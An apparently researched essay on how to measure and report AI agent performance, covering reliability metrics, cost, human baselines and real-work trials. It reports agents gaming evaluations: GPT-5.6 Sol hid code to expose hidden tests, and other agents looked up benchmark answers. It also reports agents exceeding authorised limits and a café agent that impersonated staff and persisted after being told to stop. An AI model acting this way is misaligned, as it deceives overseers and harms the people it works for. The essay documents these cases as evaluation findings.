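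Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. The fraction in the first formula is the share of those picks that contain only failures, and the second formula gives the share that contain only successes. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose three of five runs succeed and $k$ is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the 60% success rate to estimate pass^2 gives 0.36. This method overestimates on average, because random variation in the measured rate raises the average of its square.

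Consider two agents that both average 80%.

| | Agent A passes every task 80% of the time | Agent B always passes the same 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

Agent A would suit a programmer who can check each attempt automatically and try again. Retrying doesn't fix Agent B's failures, but B would suit a shop that processes the same kinds of refund every day, once the shop has found out which kinds B can handle.

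In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how reliability has changed across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, the general-assistance benchmark, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks, in which earlier checking had found errors. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

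Accuracy rose a good deal on both τ-bench and GAIA, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents mostly handled broken tools. They were less reliable when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Their confidence became better calibrated, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

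How worrying this is depends on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. For consistent outcomes, they use

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the measured success rate on task $t$. Using true success rates, Agent A scores 0.36 and Agent B scores 1. But an agent that fails every task also scores 1. This may be part of the reason small models often did as well as large ones on consistency, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

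Five runs per task is also a small number, so an agent whose success on every task was a coin flip would average 0.2 when it should score 0. Consistent outcomes make up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. An agent also loses marks if its runs differ in cost or in the order of their steps, which many users wouldn't mind. The finding that reliability has hardly improved is therefore weaker than it sounds, and pass^k is easier to interpret for someone who wants the job done every time.

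### How much could be luck

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would give a different score. If an agent attempts $m$ tasks once each and succeeds on a fraction $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

A score of 60% on 50 tasks has a 95% margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 50} \approx 0.136$, or about 14 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46% or as high as 74%. With 500 tasks the margin would be about 4 points. In Epoch AI's prompt experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond depending on the prompt and settings, but with 198 questions the differences weren't statistically significant.

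Repeating each task reduces the margin of error for some agents but not others. On 50 tasks with one run each, Agents A and B both have a margin of about 11 points. With eight runs per task, A's margin falls to about 4 points because its results vary only between runs of the same task. B's margin stays at 11 because its score depends entirely on which tasks the tester picked. A tester who treats 400 runs on 50 tasks as 400 separate tasks will usually publish a margin that is too narrow. The tester can avoid this by averaging each task's runs first, then calculating the margin from the 50 averages.

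### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The margin covers only chance. Testers still have to decide what counts as a success, and in one case that decision changed the result more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

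| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first rule gives an agent no credit for a task it cheated on, even if it might have solved the task honestly. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate what the model can do, but it is a fair estimate of how much honest work this agent delivers. The third rule mainly gives credit for exploiting the grader.

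Leaving out the runs where an agent cheated probably biases the score, because agents are likely to cheat more on tasks they find hard, and dropping those tasks leaves an easier set. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Even before any runs were dropped, only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

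METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR adds that its prompt wording may have affected how often the agent cheated. A published horizon should therefore come with the number of cheating runs, the rule for counting them and what the agent was told about permitted methods.

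METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but readers should know when a developer has that power.

### What the run was allowed to cost

Agents often score higher when testers let them spend more, so rankings can depend on the budget. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks on a budget of $1 per task and 55% on $10, while another solves 40% on $1 and 70% on $10. The second agent ranks below the first at $1 per task but above it at $10.

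METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability describes three simple ways to report how score relates to spending. A tester can fix the budget and compare scores, raise the budget until scores level off, or fix a score and compare the cost of reaching it. The second method fails if scores never level off, and the third fails if an agent can't reach the chosen score. Publishing the whole curve of score against spending avoids both problems but takes more runs.

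Some testers divide the cost of an attempt by the chance of success to get the cost of one success. For the first agent, this is $2 at the small budget. The calculation is valid only if retries are independent and someone can recognise a success. Agent B's retries are not independent, because on a fifth of the tasks it would never succeed, however much it spent.

METR would also tell people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, since anyone plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. It isn't clear how large this effect is. Models tested on ARC-AGI-3 aren't told how they are scored, although their scores depend heavily on how few actions they take.

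The time horizon leaves the agent's budget partly unspecified. To deal with this on tasks that have a continuous score, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*. If $s_A(x)$ is the agent's score after spending $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ is a person's, the expenditure horizon is

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\},$$

the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person. Above it, the money is better spent on people.

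METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors suggested in interviews that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents, starting from a record that contestants had already reduced to 85.56 seconds.

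The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-tested them. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while a person with $10,000 would be expected to gain about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a report that counted only the model's own charges would have missed most of the spending. The estimate of human costs is much less certain. For an agent that quickly gains 1.5% and then gets stuck, the horizon is $3,750 if a 1% gain costs $2,500 in human work, and $7,500 if it costs $5,000. METR argues that such errors should not change the ranking of agents, which seems right, but they may change the dollar amounts. The measure also does not cover people working with agents, and it has no finite value once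 agents beat people at every budget. METR's tests left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Cost also affects how to read the time-horizon trend. Ord argues that if costs are growing faster than horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from rising spending. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. This is compatible with the NanoGPT result, because agents can be very cheap on tasks they can finish even if extra spending helps little on tasks where they have stopped finding new approaches.

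### Which people, and which safeguards

"Better than humans" means little until the reader knows which humans. The three comparisons below used quite different people.

| Comparison | Who | How many | Pay | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public | About 500, roughly ten per game | $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 per game finished | The game's controls, with no scratch pad or code |
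| METR's time horizons | Skilled professionals new to the project | About three successes per task | Hourly, with bonuses for success and speed | Generally the same as the agents |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Prolific contributors | Two, by interview | $150 an hour, assumed by METR | Their own |

Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore measured against ordinary people playing without aids. An experienced player with a notebook might do better. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no comparable tools.

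Even the cost of having a person do a task depends on what the tester counts. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Most employers would use the first figure. A report should show how it calculated a cost as well as the cost itself.

The report should separately state whether safeguards were on during the test. Many developers add filters and monitors to a model before selling it. Testing without them gives better evidence of what the model itself can or would do, while testing with them shows what customers will get, including refusals that a grader may count as failures. METR had access to both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests fewer restrictions.

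The launch post for Astra shows how easily a report can leave this condition unclear. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting these results doesn't state whether Astra's safeguards were also off. If they were on, the comparison would mix an improvement in the model with the effect of the safeguards. The number of runs matters too, because even zero cases in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

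### A short reporting standard

Most of these conditions fit in a small table next to the score.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, reasoning effort, harness version and host |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, any tasks left out, and how technical errors count |
| Repetition | Runs per task, average success, pass^k and the margin of error |
| Rules | Permitted tools and data, the number of cheating runs and how they count |
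| Budget | Limits on money, tokens and time, the actual cost, and whether the agent knew the limits |
| People | Who they were, how many, their pay and tools, and how many failed |
| Safeguards | On or off, stated for each system |
| Record | Date, who ran the test, who could block publication, the logs and any later corrections |

Corrections should be reported alongside a score because scores change after publication. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered metrics. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort result. The published post used the higher score from another setting. Such changes can be innocent, but readers can't judge them without an explanation.

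*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) already follows much of this standard. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, and its software records the model, harness, tokens and dollar cost of every run. The leaderboard marks the systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy. On one science benchmark, for example, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Recording tokens as well as dollars allows anyone to recalculate the costs when prices change. Dates matter both because prices change and because, as the researchers found, some hosts replace a model with a different version under the same name without notice.

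Kapoor and colleagues also publish their logs and use language models to search them. Through these searches, they found agents that looked for the benchmark's answers online and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found leaked data in one harness for the airline test and excluded that harness's results after paying for the runs.

The leaderboard compares models, harnesses and benchmarks, so it would need additions to cover people and safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues, who include some of the leaderboard's researchers, publish their five-run reliability results on its website.

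Repeated runs are the expensive part of the standard, but they often cost less than testers might fear. The leaderboard's runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. At that price, eight runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $1,500 per system. Most testers could not afford to repeat all of ARC-AGI-3, where a single setting cost between $17,000 and $50,000, but they could repeat a random sample of its games.

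## How well do test scores predict performance in real work?

A benchmark score describes performance only on the benchmark's own tasks, even when it is published with all its test conditions. Lee points out that these tasks are usually well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A task at work is often tied to other tasks and people, and its goal can change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the result is good.

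Test designers usually lose some precision when they make a benchmark more like real work. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), tasks designed by experts specify their requirements most precisely, while tasks set in a professional's working files reproduce more of what happens when someone delegates real work. A precise brief makes grading easier, but it also leaves the agent less to do. For example, an agent told to "find a hall for 150 people near the station for under $8,000" doesn't have to decide what the conference needs, which is the hardest part of choosing a venue.

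### Benchmarks made from real jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's best-known attempt to close the gap between test scores and performance in real work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The model produces a deliverable, and experts compare it with one by a professional without knowing which is which.

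Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that when the test launched in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, people graded the work at launch, while AI models graded it for the later result. Wiblin suspects that human experts would be less generous to the model. He also notes that less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human work, so the improvement is clearly large, but its size is uncertain. Having experts grade a sample of the new work would settle this fairly cheaply.

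GDPval tests well-scoped tasks, not whole jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the task included more context. An employee often has to find that context first, by asking a colleague or reading old emails.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests agents on larger pieces of work, using projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. At launch in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, far below GDPval's 40% a month earlier. The result is now too old to be evidence about current agents.

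The results of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, fall between the two. More than 250 industry experts helped build over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work, with outcomes that graders can verify. Its developers wanted to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Agents completed about one task in four, but their average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%.

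| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Experts at launch, AI models later | Models won about 40% of comparisons (September 2025); professionals won under 5% against Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | Human evaluators | 2.5% of projects acceptable (October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | More than 250 industry experts | Checks on verifiable outcomes | About one task in four; below 1% on the hardest tier (2026) |

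These percentages measure different things. A model can win a GDPval comparison with a flawed report if the professional's is worse, but a full pass on Agents' Last Exam requires a complete result. Larger projects also give a model more chances to fail. AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, has thousands of messy input files and stakeholders who want different things. Wiblin reports that Fable completed everything a task required only about 3% of the time, although it did many parts well. Models of roughly the same generation had almost stopped losing GDPval comparisons.

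Other benchmarks include particular difficulties of office work. According to *ShellBench* (2026), Workspace-Bench gives agents several past versions of some files, and AutomationBench plants misleading records in simulated business software. Of the seven sets of professional tasks that *ShellBench* compares, only AutomationBench has a safety component, so a high score on the others is little evidence that the agent stayed within limits an employer would set.

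### Would anyone accept the result?

Software provides the best evidence on whether work that passes a test is usable, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide which changes to *merge*, or add to the project's main code.

In August 2025, METR published a small study in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of the passing work ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

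In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review agents' fixes for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. That is far more than the 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes that failed stricter tests. The two figures cover different agents, but a gap in this direction makes sense because maintainers can reject working code that is hard for others to understand.

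The agents in the March study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to the reviewers. A human contributor whose first version is rejected normally revises it. One round of comments could therefore close some of the gap between passing and merging, though the reviewer's time would then have to be counted too.

Research has no equivalent of a test suite, so for *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team turned to people who could judge the work. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The team calls this a *shadow evaluation*, since the agent shadows a study that people have already done. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorised the results or looked them up.

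The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped these based on poor or artificial data. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

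Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves, so the logs are more convincing than the verdicts. If an agent notices a serious flaw, has money and time left, and still doesn't change course, the reviewers' preferences can't explain that failure.

### Agents in charge of real projects

Field trials let an agent deal with real customers. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and after one of them asked for a tungsten cube, it began stocking metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Simulated customers follow rules that a designer wrote, and few designers would have anticipated demand for tungsten cubes.

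A second phase with newer models went considerably better, but Anthropic had also improved the agent's tools and procedures, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

The same problem affects AI Village, a project in which several models work on public goals over weeks. Wiblin reports that the agents raised $2,000 for charity, organized a park event that 23 people attended, recruited 39 participants for an experiment, and sold $200 of merchandise. He calls this record thin and says the agents spend too much time planning. They are much better than earlier models, which forgot what they were doing. But the models, goals and software have all changed during the project, so these results don't form a trend.

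Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin gives their accounts as of early July 2026.

| | Café, after about two months | Shop, after about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | From $18,000 to $2,000 | From $94,000 to $64,000 |
| What the agent managed | Hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband | Handles daily operations reasonably well |
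| What went wrong | Missed order deadlines; bought 120 eggs with no way to cook them | Ordered too many toilet seats and sold the spares; has almost no long-term strategy |

The balances alone are poor evidence of how well the agent manages, because rent accounts for most of the shop's losses and many new cafés run by people also lose money. To learn whether the agent is a worse manager than a person, Andon Labs would need to compare it with human managers at several similar cafés. That would be expensive, and the cafés would still differ in location, staff and season.

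The café agent's actions along the way are more informative. It invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It then impersonated an Andon Labs employee while applying for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. A simulated licensing office could include the same opportunity for impersonation, but only if its designer had thought of it.

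Real trials are hard to repeat, largely because they involve the real people and institutions that make them informative. Testers can't reset a licensing office or make customers forget last week's bad service, and staff learn to work around the agent's usual behavior. Each trial is a single run, so it can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often.

### Naam's case against the time-horizon chart

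AI companies have records of how thousands of real requests turned out, a much larger sample than any café provides. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used such records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

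Naam says that benchmark-based estimates are 41 times the figure for Google and 33 times the figure for OpenAI. These imply 80% horizons of about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, neither of which METR has measured. The comparison relies on a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart before the November update was three to four hours. Four hours is still 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, and the agents OpenAI used in October were newer than the model on the chart.

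OpenAI's published success rates for two ranges of task length allow a rough check. The calculation below places each success rate at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
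| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimated 80% horizon for October supports Naam's claim that the horizon is only minutes long. It matches his 16 minutes exactly, but this is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upward and this calculation includes no such adjustment. The calculation also extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two ranges.

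Naam's claim about slow growth is less well supported. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and the rough estimate from March to October is consistent with that. But the estimated 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to METR's pace.

The two can differ this much because some real requests fail no matter how good the agent is. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Adjusting for this in both months would put the 80% horizon at 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October, which would cut its doubling time from 19 months to about nine. Naam reports that such adjustments hardly change his conclusions, which seems right for the size of the gap but not for the rate of growth.

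Naam has Google data for only one period, so he can't use it to settle the question of growth. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, fits his general picture. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Part of the gap comes from how the two sources measure human time. Naam acknowledges an estimate that experts in the field could be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, a task they put at two hours might take METR's testers a day or more. That could explain most of the difference at 50%, where METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is about seven times the rough OpenAI estimate. It wouldn't fully explain the difference at 80%.

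METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR's tasks have automatic checks, whereas OpenAI said in September that it used an AI classifier to judge its researchers' sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that post involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, which it says count tasks that agents complete on their own. Even then, work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

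Workers choose what to delegate. This is another possible reply to Naam, but it strengthens his point about current ability, because if researchers hand over only what they expect to work, agents would do worse on the rest of the job. The effect on the trend could go either way. Progress will look slower if researchers trust agents with harder tasks, and faster if they learn which tasks suit agents. OpenAI itself warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

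The choice of tasks could greatly affect the overall success rate, because agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. If a team split its requests equally between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If 70% of its requests were for monitoring, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agent.

AI could also speed up research even if it can only do short tasks on its own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. A researcher supervising a dozen agents, each doing 20-minute jobs, could get much more done even if none of the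 agents can work alone all day. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Naam is therefore right that an employer can't tell from METR's chart how long a job to give an AI system. His claim that the gap is widening depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

### From a score to a decision

A large rise in a benchmark score, with the same tasks and grader, is reasonable evidence that agents have improved at similar work. OpenAI's internal success rates rose sharply in months when public scores were also rising. But nobody can reliably convert points on a test into tasks at work. Wiblin also notes that no existing evaluation can show whether agents are improving faster on clean tasks or messy ones.

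A success rate doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. OpenAI's 46% is a share of researchers' requests to agents, within one range of lengths. People still mostly do high-level planning themselves, and it was a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. The same is true of GDPval, because an agent that wins 95% of comparisons on separate tasks hasn't shown that it can decide which tasks need doing.

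An agent with a low success rate can still be useful if people spend little time instructing it and checking its work. Benchmark scores don't measure that time. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. If instructing and checking take 30 minutes and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average is $30 + 0.54 \times 120 \approx 95$ minutes, which saves 25 minutes. If instructing and checking take an hour, the average is about 125 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

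In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, so they evidently think the agents are worth having. The respondents work for the company that sells the agents, and the question was hypothetical, but they also use agents every day and know how often they fail.

An employer can get better evidence from a small trial with its own work. It should pick tasks at random from all incoming work, before anyone decides which ones suit an agent, and have the people who would normally receive the results judge them. Recording the minutes that staff spend on instructions, checking and repairs would show whether the agent saves time. A trial of 50 tasks would still leave a wide margin of error, but the tasks would be representative of the employer's work.

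## What should each entry in a state-of-the-art list contain?

Most people who want to know what AI agents can do won't run their own trials, so they depend on public lists. In spring 2026, two such lists gave different top scores for Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported 93%, while TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page, which two campaign groups maintain, reported 55%. TakeOverBench noted that its figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was six months old, so newer models probably explain most of the gap. Readers can't confirm this because the AI Index doesn't name the system that scored 93%, and neither list describes the harness.

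### What five lists tell a reader

The AI Index covers agents through six benchmarks. It describes the tasks in plain language and gives the best recent score, but leaves out the harness and the margin of error. For GAIA, OSWorld and WebArena, it adds a human baseline. One chart also converts scores into percentages of the human baseline. On OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 66.3% of tasks and computer science students completed about 72%, so the converted score is 92%. A reader who misses the conversion can be badly misled. The text says that performance on SWE-bench Verified came "close to 100%" in 2025, but elsewhere Stanford HAI lists scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same test.

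Of the five, AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report is the most careful about repeated runs. Unless a caption says otherwise, AISI ran each model ten times on each task, and it shows error bars where they apply. For SWE-bench, it plots the best model in a minimal harness separately from the best complete agent, which shows how much the harness contributed. However, the report tracks the best result so far instead of comparing named models, and it only covers models released by October 2025. Readers learn that some system could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, but they can't check or update that figure.

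Otto (2026) announced TakeOverBench, a joint project of PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. The list takes its dangerous abilities from Shevlane and colleagues and links them to four scenarios in which AI takes control. Deception, one of the original nine abilities, has no entry. Each of the others has one benchmark, except weapons acquisition, which has one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. A single benchmark is weak evidence for a broad ability. The entry for political strategy, for instance, relies on ForecastBench, which tests how well a system can predict events but not whether it could win an election.

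The most useful feature of TakeOverBench is a count of the months since each entry's last update. In April 2026, the count was 13 months for three of the nine entries. A list should also keep a benchmark's own units, as the site's planning entry shows. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 12%, which is the model's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes as a share of 40 hours. When the site launched, 100% meant 8 hours, so the same result would have been 60%, but the maintainers changed the scale a week later.

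Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each have an index that combines many tests into one number. Epoch also maintains the database of scores behind its index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that Epoch uses consistent set-ups for its own runs, but that the outside results it collects generally don't use the same harness for every model.

| List | What a reader learns about agents | What is missing |
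|---|---|---|
| AI Index | What six agent tests involve, the best scores and some human baselines | Harness, margin of error and sometimes the system's name |
| Epoch AI's data and index | How models from different years compare on one scale | A separate figure for agentic ability |
| Artificial Analysis index | How current models rank, with a separate index for coding agents | The number alone doesn't show which tests a model failed |
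| AISI's report | Trends based on repeated runs, and the effect of the harness | Comparisons of named models, and details of high-risk tasks |
| TakeOverBench | Which danger each score is meant to represent, and how old it is | A second test for each ability, and consistent units |

### How a combined index works

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

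$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

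Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for these two models on three invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 2 | 77% | 96% |
| Hard, varied tasks | 2.5 | 2 | 14% | 57% |
| Hard, similar tasks | 2.5 | 6 | 0.5% | 71% |

The formula can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 90%, while another takes only the second benchmark and scores 40%. Solving for capability gives

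$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score. The first model comes out at 2.1 and the second at 2.3, so the model with the lower score gets the higher rating.

The difficulties aren't known in advance, so a program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. This works only if many models have scores on several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three results or fewer. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

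### What one number gains and loses

An index is useful mainly because it can compare models across years. GPT-4 would score close to zero on the hardest current tests, and current models would get nearly everything right on the tests of GPT-4's time. On the index's scale, the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Defenders can also point out that the capability score correlates with a measure outside the index. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, although its formula doesn't include task length. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare explained a median of 62%. A few explained more than the index did, but only on small numbers of models.

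The main thing a single capability rating loses is the system's profile of strengths and weaknesses. Suppose two tests, one of coding and one of vision, each have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. One system scores 60% on both, and another scores 90% on coding and 30% on vision. The best-fitting capability is 2.2 for both systems. The rating also depends on how the tests are divided. If the coding test's owner republishes it as two half-length tests, coding counts twice and the second system's rating rises to 2.4, even though neither the system nor the questions have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In their data, Claude models tended to score above the formula's predictions on SWE-bench Verified and below them on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They cite another analysis of much the same data, which found a second dimension that combined strong coding with weak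 vision and mathematics. Its author called this dimension "Claudiness".

The results OpenAI published at GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026 include a more extreme case. Astra scored 61.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.7 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, and both scored about 74% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Gemini 19.1%. Someone choosing an agent for command-line work would learn very little from the index.

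Some critics doubt that benchmarks measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that they were historically designed to show how useful a method is for practical applications, not to measure general cognition. A benchmark represents an ability partly because researchers have agreed to treat it that way, as the definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) makes clear. An index built from benchmarks reflects those choices. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they consider relevant.

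This criticism is fair if someone reads the index as a measure of general intelligence, but weaker if the index is only meant to show how fast models are improving on existing kinds of test. A public list could reasonably print an index once, at the top, to show the pace of change. The list's entries about particular abilities should come from individual benchmarks.

### Ten fields

An entry should contain these ten fields, each of which prevents one of the wrong conclusions readers are most likely to draw.

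| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Claim in one sentence | Turning a result on one set of tasks into "AI can use a computer" |
| Task and success rule | Reading partial credit as a share of finished tasks |
| System and harness | Giving the model credit for the harness's work |
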